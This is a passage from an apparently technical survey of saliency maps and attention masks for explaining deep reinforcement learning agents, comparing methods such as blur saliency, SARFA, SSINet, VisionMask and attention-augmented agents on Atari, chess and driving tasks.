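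All of these maps used frames from games that the fully trained agents played. This keeps the maps comparable, but a half-trained Breakout agent may never have reached a position with a tunnel in the wall. Its unfocused map there could be due to the unfamiliar frame as much as to a lack of skill.

The maps also gave clues about agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the map highlighted the corridors where the agent had eaten the dots, but not the ghosts or Pac-Man itself. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it had little reason to learn that ghosts were dangerous. In Frostbite, where the agent must jump between floating platforms, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. In the driving game Enduro, it highlighted distant mountains instead of the car ahead.

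Greydanus and colleagues also measured the importance of memory by shrinking the LSTM's stored values by 1% and recording how much the agent's choices changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball hit the paddle. They caution that the agent might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### The hint-pixel experiment

None of these readings has a known right answer, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they knew what the map should show. They started with a strong "expert" agent for each of the three games and added a row of hint pixels at the top of the screen, one for each action. Only the pixel for the expert's most likely action lit up.

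Greydanus and colleagues then trained new agents to copy the expert. The overfit agents saw correct hints at the top of the screen, so they could copy the expert by reading the hints. The control agents saw random hints and had to rely on the game. The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline. They could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play.

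In all three games, the saliency maps differed clearly between the overfit and control agents, with the overfit agents' saliency falling on the hint pixels. In some frames the ball was salient for an overfit agent too. The experiment shows that the method can find a cue that the network uses, but this was an easy case because each hint was small, isolated and contained the whole answer in one frame. The result is weaker evidence that the method can find cues such as speed, or the distance between a bird and a pipe.

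### The test with non-experts

Greydanus and colleagues next asked 31 students at Oregon State University to judge one overfit agent and one control agent playing Breakout. The students first watched both agents without saliency maps and answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with the maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

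| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18, and the number who answered wrongly fell from 15 to 8. In written comments, students generally said they switched after seeing that the first agent responded mainly to "the green dots", which were the hint pixels.

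Participants also said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without the maps, 67.7% said the overfit agent used the ball, while with the maps the same percentage named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because the maps also highlighted the paddle and the bricks.

The maps helped, though 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the control agent. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing. The students also had only two agents to compare, one of which had an obvious flaw. It would be harder to find a flaw in a single agent without knowing that it had one.

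### SARFA: scoring the chosen action

A saliency map can highlight a patch that has nothing to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White's bishop moves to b6 and traps a rook and a queen. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight it although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a score based on all the actions highlights the pawn, even though the value of the chosen move stays the same.

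Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), measures two things. The first is how much a perturbation hurts the chosen action $\hat{a}$ compared with the others. SARFA turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1 and takes the drop in the chosen action's share between the original state $s$ and the perturbed state $s'$:

$$p_s = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = p_s - p_{s'}$$

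The second is how much the perturbation rearranges the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the rest in the same way, and calls the result $P_{\text{rem}}$. It then measures the difference between the two states by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. The final score combines the two parts by a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

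$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The earlier numbers show the difference if we treat them as Q-values. When they change from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5, the first action's share falls from 0.629 to 0.449, so $\Delta p$ is 0.179. The other two actions' shares stay nearly the same relative to each other, so $K$ is about 0.996 and the score is 0.30. When all three values rise by 1, $\Delta p$ and the score are both zero.

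In Flappy Bird, SARFA would solve the problem of the doomed bird, where blurring a pipe raises both Q-values equally. Its second part, $K$, would have no effect because the game has only two actions. Removing the chosen action leaves one, whose share is always 1, so $K$ is always 1. Saulières lists a 2023 method by Yan that also deals with shifts common to all Q-values, by measuring the change in the advantage.

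Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people with 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000, a good club standard. Each tried to solve 15 puzzles, some with a map of the correct move and some without:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

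Players did worse with maps from either older method than with no map. Puri and colleagues write that Iyer and colleagues' method was slightly better than no map, but their own figures show the opposite. Evidently, a map that highlights the wrong pieces can mislead people who could have solved the puzzle alone. In a second test, strong players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than the other methods. Agreement with experts is a reasonable standard for a puzzle with one correct move, but it does not show which pieces the chess program used.

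The evidence from Atari is more limited. Puri and colleagues reused agents and frames from Greydanus and colleagues, and showed examples from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders in which SARFA highlighted smaller areas. A smaller area is easier to read but may leave out something important.

Like the blur method, SARFA tests one location at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Both methods also work by removing information, so neither can directly show that an empty space is important. In Flappy Bird, the gap between the pipes matters, but it contains nothing to blur. Any saliency in the middle of the gap would come from the ends of the pipes, which the edge of the mask also blurs slightly.

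### Object saliency: removing whole objects

People describe games in terms of balls, ghosts and bricks, and a map can do the same if it scores objects instead of pixels. Li, Sycara and Iyer, in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), proposed this approach, and Iyer and colleagues later tested it with people. Their program finds objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of each object across the screen and looks for close matches. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour and compares the Q-values of the chosen action:

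$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s_o$ is the frame without the object. Suppose that moving right has a Q-value of 5.0 in Ms. Pac-Man. If removing a row of pellets lowers it to 4.7, the pellets score +0.3 and count as a "good" object. If removing a ghost raises it to 5.8, the ghost scores −0.8 and counts as "bad". The sign is useful, and the blur method loses it by squaring its scores. The amount of computation also depends on the number of objects instead of the size of the screen, so a frame with 20 objects needs 20 altered frames, while the blur method needs 256.

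Puri and colleagues object that this score still has the weakness SARFA addresses, because a ghost that lowers the Q-values of all four directions equally gets a large score.

Iyer and colleagues tested their maps on 40 people at the University of Pittsburgh. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man twice and then judged whether three frames of an object saliency map came from the same clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so people seemed to learn to read the maps.

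The second task was to predict Pac-Man's next move. Half the participants saw three screenshots after the clip, and the other half saw three saliency maps. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. Results varied a lot between clips. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to turn left, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down. The map helped most there because the agent did something a person would not. On another clip, the screenshot group did better. The maps showed neither the walls of the maze nor what each object was, and Iyer and colleagues think that longer training would have helped participants use them.

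Sundar replaced template matching with a segmentation algorithm, so no one has to supply a picture of each object, and filled the gap left by a removed object by extending the surrounding pixels inwards. With a minimum segment size of five pixels, the algorithm could again miss a very small ball. Sundar also reversed the formula to $Q(s_o,a) - Q(s,a)$, so an object that supports the action has a negative score and looks dark. A reader who assumes the opposite sign would think that object counts against the action.

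### Extensions since 2025

The blur method is still available as a standard tool. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the xaitk-saliency software package, reproduces it for a Breakout agent. Recent research has focused more on combining many maps, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits a few hand-picked frames.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 frames and repeat this throughout training. This gives a curve for each object, such as the share of saliency on the ball. Most of their maps use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of the layer below according to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. The total stays the same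 at every layer. They repeat their main Atari comparisons with gradient and blur maps.

Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms with identical networks in Breakout. At first, the share of saliency on the ball and paddle grew for all four, before the agents' scores improved much. Later, saliency shifted back to the bricks for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, ending at about 60%, compared with only about 20% for two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while the others played about as well as before. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO had similar final scores, so comparing scores alone would not have shown this difference.

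Adding up the saliency within each object gives large objects higher totals, since a wall of bricks has far more pixels than a ball. Beylier and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing different agents on the same frames, but it still affects comparisons between the ball's share and the bricks' share. The method also needs labels for the objects in every frame, and it cannot easily represent distances or speeds.

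They also built versions of Pong to study the effect of rewards. In one, a second ball had no effect on the score. It was still somewhat salient in the trained agents' maps, and in a separate test where the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for this one. In all versions, the agent's own paddle became salient late in training, around when play improved. This fits the 2018 Pong maps, in which the paddle stood out, although the game and the learning algorithm were different.

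Other agents represent a scene as a set of objects, so no separate program has to find the objects afterwards. One such agent, in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives each object an attention weight. In robot navigation tasks, the part of the agent that estimates value put almost all its weight on the target, while the part that chooses actions also gave some weight to other objects.

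## Attention masks trained on a finished agent

Researchers can test whether the parts of the screen that an attention mask highlights are enough for the agent to make its decision. They multiply the frame by the mask, which dims or blacks out everything with a low weight, and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. The blur method, SARFA and object saliency do not test this, because each changes one part of the screen at a time.

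In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network called SSINet (self-supervised interpretable network) to produce such masks for agents that had already finished learning. It is self-supervised because the training signal comes from the agent's own outputs, so nobody has to label the important pixels. The method leaves the agent unchanged, so the agent doesn't need attention layers of its own.

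### Two requirements in one loss

Shi and colleagues require the agent to act almost the same on the masked frame as on the original. They also require the mask to keep as little of the frame as possible. Without the second requirement, a mask of all ones would be a perfect solution, and without the first, a mask of all zeros would be. The loss adds the two together:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi(m_i \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i)\right\|_2^2 + \alpha\left\|m_i\right\|_1\right)$$

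Here $s_i$ is one of the $N$ frames in a training batch, $m_i$ is its mask, and $\pi$ is the agent's output, which in an Atari game is a probability for each action. The first term measures how much the mask changes the output. The second adds up the weights in the mask, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for keeping a pixel.

The loss compares probabilities, so the mask can leave out a patch that raises all the logits equally. The blur method's actor map would highlight that patch.

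Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.04$. If the mask were simply summed over pixels, keeping just 25 pixels would add as much to the loss as the largest possible mismatch between two sets of action probabilities, so their software probably averages the mask over the frame.

### Training the mask network

SSINet uses the U-Net design from image segmentation. An encoder turns the frame into small, coarse feature maps, and a decoder enlarges them to the size of the frame. The decoder also receives copies of the encoder's finer maps, which help it draw sharp edges. A sigmoid at the end keeps every weight in the mask between 0 and 1.

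The encoder is the agent's own stack of convolutional layers. Training has two stages:

1. The agent learns to play by reinforcement learning, in most of the experiments with the PPO algorithm. It then plays on while the program records 50,000 frames together with its outputs.
2. The program freezes all the agent's weights and trains only the decoder, going through the recorded frames 30 times. The error passes back through the frozen agent to the mask, and from there to the decoder.

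Reusing the encoder speeds up training and lowers the risk of overfitting. It also limits the decoder to features the agent computes. Shi and colleagues say the method works for any agent that takes images, but they built their agents' convolutional layers to match SSINet's encoder. An agent with a different network would need a decoder designed to fit it.

Once trained, the network produces a mask in one pass, whereas the blur method needs 257 passes per frame. In the Atari games, the same mask covers all four images in the frame stack, so it cannot show whether the agent used the newest image or an older one.

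### Playing from masked frames

Shi and colleagues tested SSINet on several Atari games, including Tennis, Riverraid and Breakout, and on Duckietown, a driving simulator. The Duckietown agent receives colour images from one camera and outputs a speed and a steering angle. It earns reward for staying near the centre of the right-hand lane and facing along it. The agent learned on one map and then drove on ten, which were plain and city versions of five routes.

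In Tennis, the masks kept the players, the net and the ball. In Duckietown, they kept the white line at the edge of the road and the dashed yellow line in the middle. The agent acted almost the same on these masked frames as on the full ones.

On nine of the ten maps, the agent earned a higher average return over 15 drives with masked frames than with full frames. Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks keep the relevant information and filter out the rest. However, a mask that kept everything affecting the agent would leave its return about the same. The consistent rise suggests that the scenery made the agent drive worse, and the mask leaves this influence out of the explanation.

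They also compared SSINet with the blur method and a gradient method. For each method, they trained new agents that could see only the pixels its maps marked, and averaged the returns over five training runs:

| Game | SSINet | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

SSINet's masks clearly preserve more of what a player needs. But a new agent can learn from any useful pixels, including ones the original agent ignored. The comparison therefore shows how useful the marked pixels are for learning the game, but is weaker evidence that the masks are faithful to the original agent.

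### Scoring masks against the road markings

To score the masks directly, Shi and colleagues marked the "true" features by hand in Duckietown images. They chose the right edge line and the dashed centre line, because the agent earns reward for keeping to the right lane and people drive by these lines too. The *feature overlapping rate* (FOR) is the share of the true features that the mask keeps, and the *background elimination rate* (BER) is the share of the background that it removes:

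$$\text{FOR} = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{BER} = \frac{|B| - |B \cap E|}{|B|}$$

$E$ is the area the mask keeps, $T$ the true features and $B$ the background. Suppose the lines cover 1,200 of the 19,200 pixels in an image. A mask that keeps 900 of those pixels and 3,600 of the other 18,000 has a FOR of 0.75 and a BER of 0.80.

Shi and colleagues then trained several SSINets for one agent with different values of $\alpha$, and compared the scores of their masks with the returns the agent earned from the masked frames. Across four maps, FOR alone accounted for 27% to 55% of the variation in return, BER alone for less than 9%, and their product for 50% to 76%. The F1 score, another common way to combine two kinds of error, accounted for at most 16%, so how well mask scores track returns depends a lot on the formula used to combine the errors.

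The agent drives best in these results when it can see the lines and little else, but this doesn't establish that it relies on the lines when it sees the whole road, because FOR and BER measure agreement with a person's idea of what matters.

The scores also varied with the training algorithm. Masks for the SAC and TD3 agents had a FOR close to one but a low BER, meaning that they kept nearly all of the lines but also much of the background. These agents drove less steadily than the PPO agent, whose masks removed most of the background. Shi and colleagues think the background information made the SAC and TD3 agents drive worse.

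Shi and colleagues explain the PPO agent's failures in a similar way. On two of the city maps, the agent had to turn left at a corner it had never seen in training, surrounded by grass and a lake. Over several frames, the mask moved from the white edge line to the lake and the grass, and the agent got stuck. They call this *attention shift*. But the corner was also new to the decoder, which had learned from the agent's drives on the training map. The mask could have moved because the decoder was unreliable there, even if the agent failed for another reason. Painting over the lake and rerunning the agent would help settle this.

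### What multiplication hides

A black pixel has the value 0, so multiplying it by a mask weight doesn't change the agent's input. A higher weight only adds to the penalty, so training pushes the weight towards zero however important the pixel is. Shi and colleagues had this problem in Tennis, where an important feature is black. They solved it by adding a small value to every pixel, although this also makes the frames slightly brighter than the ones the agent learned from.

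In the Flappy Bird frames with white silhouettes on black, this training would favour a mask that keeps only the silhouettes. The mask's crisp outlines of the bird and pipes would come partly from the frame itself, and would not prove that the agent recognises those shapes. Like the blur method, the mask could not mark the empty gap between the pipes.

Missing objects are a more general problem for attention masks. A tunnel in the Breakout wall is a gap where bricks used to be, so the mask can only keep the bricks around it. Blacking out part of an intact wall also creates what looks like a tunnel. The mask may then have to keep some bricks just to stop the agent from reacting to a false tunnel, and a viewer could easily mistake those bricks for the agent's target.

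The sparsity weight $\alpha$ also affects what the mask shows. Suppose a Breakout wall covers 1,000 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, and hiding it would shift 7 percentage points of probability from one action to another. With the average weight of 0.04, keeping the wall would add 0.04 × 1,000/7,056, or about 0.0057, to the loss. The mismatch from hiding it would add 0.07², or 0.0049, so the loss is lower when the mask leaves the wall out. If $\alpha$ were 0.02, keeping the wall would add only 0.0028, and the mask would include it. Keeping a four-pixel ball adds almost nothing at either weight, so the penalty favours small objects.

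Shi and colleagues use this by raising $\alpha$ in steps and observing which features disappear last. In Duckietown, nearby lines outlasted distant ones, and the inner edges of the lines outlasted the outer edges. A series of masks is more informative than a single mask, though it still favours features that cover few pixels.

A masked frame can also be unlike anything the agent saw in training, with parts dimmed to a third of their brightness or a ball hanging in empty space. The decoder receives its error signal through the agent's network, so it could learn to exploit the network's odd reactions to such frames. It would then match the agent's actions for reasons unrelated to normal play. Using one decoder for 50,000 frames makes this harder but does not rule it out.

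The loss measures whether the kept pixels are enough to produce the agent's action, not whether the agent needs them. If either edge of the road is enough to steer by, a mask that keeps only the left edge can be as good as one that keeps only the right. Shi and colleagues call the features "causal", but the title of the journal version uses "interpretable" instead, which is closer to what their experiments show.

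### Matching the reward instead of the action

In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a mask should preserve the agent's reward, since the agent learned to pursue reward. If a car can avoid a collision by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15, a mask that has to reproduce the exact number may keep details that only affect which of the two the agent chooses.

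Their method, RL-in-RL, has the same kind of decoder and sparsity penalty as SSINet, but scores each mask by

$$\tilde{r} = -\left(R(s, \pi(s)) - R(s, \pi(m \odot s))\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the reward the game returns for an action in state $s$. The error cannot pass back through the game to the mask as it does through a neural network, because the reward function is unknown and may not be differentiable. Yang and colleagues therefore train the decoder by reinforcement learning, with $\tilde{r}$ as its reward.

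In Duckietown, a mask trained to match actions kept both white lines and the yellow centre line. RL-in-RL kept only the right white line, unless the left one was the only line in view. Yang and colleagues tested this difference by removing lines from the road. The agent drove about as well without the yellow line and slightly worse without the left line, but its return fell sharply without the right line. The yellow line is one of the two "true" features in the FOR measure, so a mask could lose points for leaving out a line that barely affects the agent's driving.

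They also trained an agent on a road without a yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line. They take this as proof that the attention is irrelevant, because the agent's decisions cannot depend on a line it never saw in training. But the agent never learned to ignore yellow lines either, so one that appears later could still change its steering.

Another of their tests suggests that the yellow line does affect the actions. Removing it made the actions on masked frames differ more from those on full frames, and adding two more yellow lines made them differ less. Yang and colleagues think the line helps to locate the car precisely, which is necessary for reproducing the exact action from a masked frame. So the yellow line seems to belong in an explanation of how the network calculates its steering, but not necessarily in one that covers only what the agent needs to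 earn its reward. Yang and colleagues say that action matching helps people predict the agent's actions, and that the two methods could complement each other.

Reward matching works less well in games where rewards are rare. Yang and colleagues' Pong agent received a nonzero reward on only 1.36% of steps. On most other steps, the immediate reward would be zero whatever the agent did, so even an empty mask would match it. In Flappy Bird, flapping and waiting usually earn the same immediate reward. A multi-step version of the method, RL-in-RL$^K$, compares the total discounted reward over $K$ steps. With $K = 10$ in Duckietown, the masks marked lines further ahead. For Flappy Bird, $K$ would have to be large enough to cover the time between a bad flap and the crash.

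Even the one-step version produced sensible-looking masks in Breakout, mostly on the ball and paddle. In the test with only masked pixels as input, it scored 2,802 in Enduro, 2,561 in Seaquest and 738 in Space Invaders, slightly better than SSINet in the first two games and about equal in the third.

### VisionMask and the actions not taken

SSINet produces one mask per frame, so it cannot show why the agent chose one action over another. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, introduced VisionMask, which produces a separate mask for each of the $K$ possible actions. At first, they trained the chosen action's mask to reproduce the choice and merged all the other masks into one. In the 2025 conference version, Zuo, Khan and colleagues added a contrast between the actions.

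For each action $i$, the program makes two altered frames:

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i), \qquad \tilde{s}_i = s \odot (1 - m_i) + r \odot m_i$$

The first keeps what the mask marks, and the second keeps everything else. Both fill the removed parts with a reference image $r$, usually the game's background, such as an empty sea in Seaquest. The mask can now mark a black object on a coloured background, because removing the object changes the frame, but it still can't mark an empty gap that looks the same as the background.

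The agent then processes all these frames. Let $z_{ij}$ be its logit for action $j$ on the frame masked for action $i$, and let $a$ be the action it chose on the original frame. The contrastive loss is

$$L_a = -\frac{1}{K}\left[\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}} + \log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is large when the mask for $a$ makes the agent prefer $a$ to the other actions. The second is large when $a$ gets a higher logit with its own mask than with the masks for other actions. Suppose a Flappy Bird agent flaps, and its logits with the flapping mask are 2.0 for flapping and 1.0 for waiting. With the waiting mask, its logit for flapping is 0.5. The fractions are then 0.73 and 0.82, and the loss is 0.26.

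The full objective adds two weighted terms, $L = L_a + \lambda_{ne}L_{ne} + \lambda_{area}L_{area}$:

$$L_{ne} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde{p}_{ij}\log\tilde{p}_{ij}, \qquad L_{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\left|\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}m_k[x,y] - a_{\max}\right|$$

Here $\tilde{p}_{ij}$ is the probability of action $j$ on the frame $\tilde{s}_i$, and $Z$ is the number of pixels. The term $L_{ne}$ is lowest when the agent assigns equal probability to all actions after losing the marked pixels. This covers a case that SSINet misses, where either edge of the road is enough to steer by. The mask must then mark both edges, because the agent could still steer by an unmarked one.

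However, an agent may strongly prefer some actions even when nothing important is left on the screen. On an empty road in Enduro, for example, it has good reason to accelerate, so the requirement of equal action probabilities may be impossible for any mask to meet.

The area term also has a problem, because it penalises masks smaller than $a_{\max}$ as well as larger ones. Zuo and colleagues describe $a_{\max}$ as an upper limit and want to allow empty masks for actions the agent did not choose. But with $a_{\max} = 0.1$, an empty mask receives the same penalty as one that keeps 20% of the screen.

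VisionMask's pictures can also make a close decision look obvious. If the agent gives two actions probabilities of 55% and 45%, VisionMask's training favors a mask that raises the first to 95%, while SSINet is trained to preserve the original probabilities.

### How VisionMask scored

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the 3D shooting game VizDoom and a motorway simulator. One of their measures is the insertion score. A program starts from the reference image, adds the frame's pixels from most to least important according to the map, and records the probability of the agent's chosen action as it goes. The score is the area under the resulting probability curve, as a percentage. A good map scores high because the probability rises early.

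| Method | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.2 | 38.0 | 21.4 | 37.7 | 11.2 | 23.6 |
| RISE | 38.0 | 39.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 14.5 | 22.1 |
| Blur | 20.2 | 33.3 | 7.9 | 14.2 | 17.2 | 24.7 |
| SARFA | 21.4 | 33.4 | 8.7 | 15.6 | 17.4 | 25.6 |
| Explainer | 49.0 | 33.1 | 30.0 | 59.2 | 17.6 | 24.4 |
| VisionMask | 67.6 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 62.8 | 18.1 | 25.8 |

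RISE tests many random masks, and Explainer is a trained mask network originally designed for image classifiers. VisionMask had the highest insertion score in every game, though its lead was tiny in VizDoom and the motorway simulator. On deletion, which removes the most important pixels first, it did best in every game except Mario, where RISE was slightly better. The comparison did not include SSINet, so it doesn't show whether the contrast between actions improves on SSINet's simpler loss.

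Another measure was how often the agent chose the same action on the masked frame as on the original. In Enduro, it did so 98.7% of the time with VisionMask and 27.4% with the blur method. The gap is partly due to the test, since VisionMask is trained to keep the action the same, and Greydanus and colleagues did not design their blur maps to be multiplied with a frame.

A high overall percentage can also hide failures on rare actions. In Zuo and colleagues' 2024 tests on Seaquest, masked frames reproduced the agent's action 95% of the time, but the average of the separate rates for each action was only 49%. The masks evidently worked well for common actions and much less well for some others, which may include the unusual decisions that people most want explained.

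The design of the mask network also matters. With the same Mario agent, VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5 with its usual network, DeepLabv3, and 56.8 with a U-Net. The choice of reference image had a similar effect. Filling with the background gave 67.5, while black, the average colour and a blur gave between 51.7 and 56.9. Some of this difference may come from the insertion test itself, since it also uses the fill.

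Zuo and colleagues also showed VisionMask's maps to 63 people, and over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. This is weaker evidence than the chess experiment with SARFA, in which players had to solve puzzles, because a map can seem helpful and still be wrong about the agent.

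## Attention layers built into the agent

Researchers can build an attention layer into the agent and train the two together. The agent then computes a mask every time it chooses an action, and the choice depends on the features that the mask has reweighted. Showing this mask to a viewer takes no extra passes through the network. The agent doesn't use the masks from SSINet and VisionMask during normal play.

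### How soft attention works

The agent's convolutional layers turn a frame into a grid of locations, each with a list of numbers, or features, that describes one patch of the screen. A soft attention layer then does three things:

1. It gives each location $i$ a score $e_i$, which a small network computes from that location's features $z_i$.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

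$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}}$$

3. It multiplies each location's features by its weight.

Here is an example with four locations from a Flappy Bird frame and two features for each:

| Location | Features | Score | Exponential of score | Weight | Reweighted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (4, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | (2.6, 0) |
| Pipe edge | (1, 3) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0.2, 0.7) |
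| Ground | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0.2) |
| Sky | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | (0.0, 0) |

Some agents pass the reweighted grid on to the next layer. Others add up its feature vectors across locations, which here gives (2.8, 0.9). The sum shows where the bird was only if the features themselves include its position.

The attention is "soft" because every location keeps some weight. This lets the error pass back through the layer, so the agent learns where to attend while it learns to play. Hard attention instead picks one location at random, using the weights as probabilities.

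Softmax weights are relative, so if a second pipe edge with a score of 2 came into view, the bird's weight would fall from 0.64 to 0.39 even though the bird had not changed. Because the weights always add up to 1, the mask marks something even when nothing on the screen matters.

### An agent that queries the screen

A multi-head attention layer computes several masks in parallel, each with its own scores. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an Atari agent with four heads. Its convolutional layers and a recurrent layer turn each colour frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations with 128 numbers each. Eight of these numbers form a *key*, which the agent uses to score the location, and the other 120 form a *value*, the information to pass on. The agent appends the same fixed 64-number code for the location's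 screen position to both.

An LSTM holds the agent's memory and produces a *query* of 72 numbers for each head. The score of a location is high when its key matches the query:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \sum_l q_l K_{ijl}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\tilde{A}_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{\tilde{A}_{i'j'}}}, \qquad a_c = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ijc}$$

In these formulas, $q$ is the query, $K$ the keys, $V$ the values and $A$ the head's attention map. The last formula sums the reweighted values over the whole screen into an "answer" of 184 numbers. The four answers are the LSTM's only information about the current frame, so the agent has to compress 64,800 value numbers into them.

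The query comes from the LSTM's state one step earlier, so what the agent looks for depends on what has happened so far in the game. A query can match content, such as ghosts anywhere on the screen, or a position, such as the road just ahead of a car. Each location's score is the sum of a content part and a position part, so researchers can compare their contributions. For example, if the parts are 3.0 and 0.5, content multiplies the location's weight by about 20 before normalising, and position multiplies it by about 1.6.

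### What the heads followed

In most games, the attention heads followed the player, enemies, power-ups and the score display. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, a head scanned the corridors the player might take next, and when it reached a ghost, the agent took or examined another path. In Enduro, one head scanned the horizon for cars and then tracked them, another focused on the road in front of the agent's car, and a third mostly tracked the agent's car and the score.

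Mott and colleagues also describe "trip wires". In Space Invaders, a spot of attention stayed on each side of the ship, and when a bullet crossed one, the agent moved the other way. In Breakout, attention spread around the ball and then narrowed to a line on its path. When the ball crossed that line, the agent moved towards the ball.

A trip wire can lie in empty space, and the blur method and SSINet cannot mark empty space. An attention layer scores a location whether or not it contains an object, so the layer could in principle mark the gap between the pipes in Flappy Bird.

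These descriptions come from watching videos of the attention maps. For a more direct test, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the image at the start of a Seaquest game, in a place where none had appeared during training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent was responding to the fish and not repeating a memorised routine. But the test changed the image and not the attention weights, so it does not show that the agent needed to attend to the fish to shoot it.

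### The effect on scores

Mott and colleagues compared their agent with two strong agents that had no attention bottleneck. A human-normalised score sets random play at 0% and human play at 100%.

| Agent | Median over Atari games | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| With an LSTM | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |
| With attention | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between games. In Seaquest, the attention agent scored 546.5%, compared with 8.5% for the agent without memory. But it scored lower than that agent in Battle Zone (2.1% against 151.9%) and Chopper Command (12.3% against 5,885.2%).

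One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS 2019, a machine learning conference, asked about these failures, reasoning that the agent could always spread its attention evenly and do at least as well as the others. But spreading attention evenly and then summing averages the whole screen, so a small enemy would almost disappear. Another reviewer asked whether the attention maps showed why the agent failed in such games. The paper does not discuss this, though it would have been a good test of the maps as explanations.

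Mott and colleagues also used seven games to train two versions whose attention did not depend on the LSTM. The median score was about 275% for both, down from 541.1% for the original design. They report large drops in six games, though Enduro is tied at about 275% in their own figures. In Seaquest, the version with a fixed query scored 1,435.9%, while the original design scored only 28.2%, far below the 546.5% it had reached in the main comparison. Scores in a single game can evidently vary a lot between training runs.

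### Two checks on the attention maps

To test whether the agent relied on dim areas of its maps, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest. The agent then played four games, 15 times each with and without the change. With the change, its score was 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest. The margins of error range from 11 to 29 percentage points, so all four results are compatible with little or no change, although the agent may have lost a fifth of its score in Breakout. It is therefore reasonable to ignore the dim areas when reading a map, but the test does not show that the agent uses all the bright ones.

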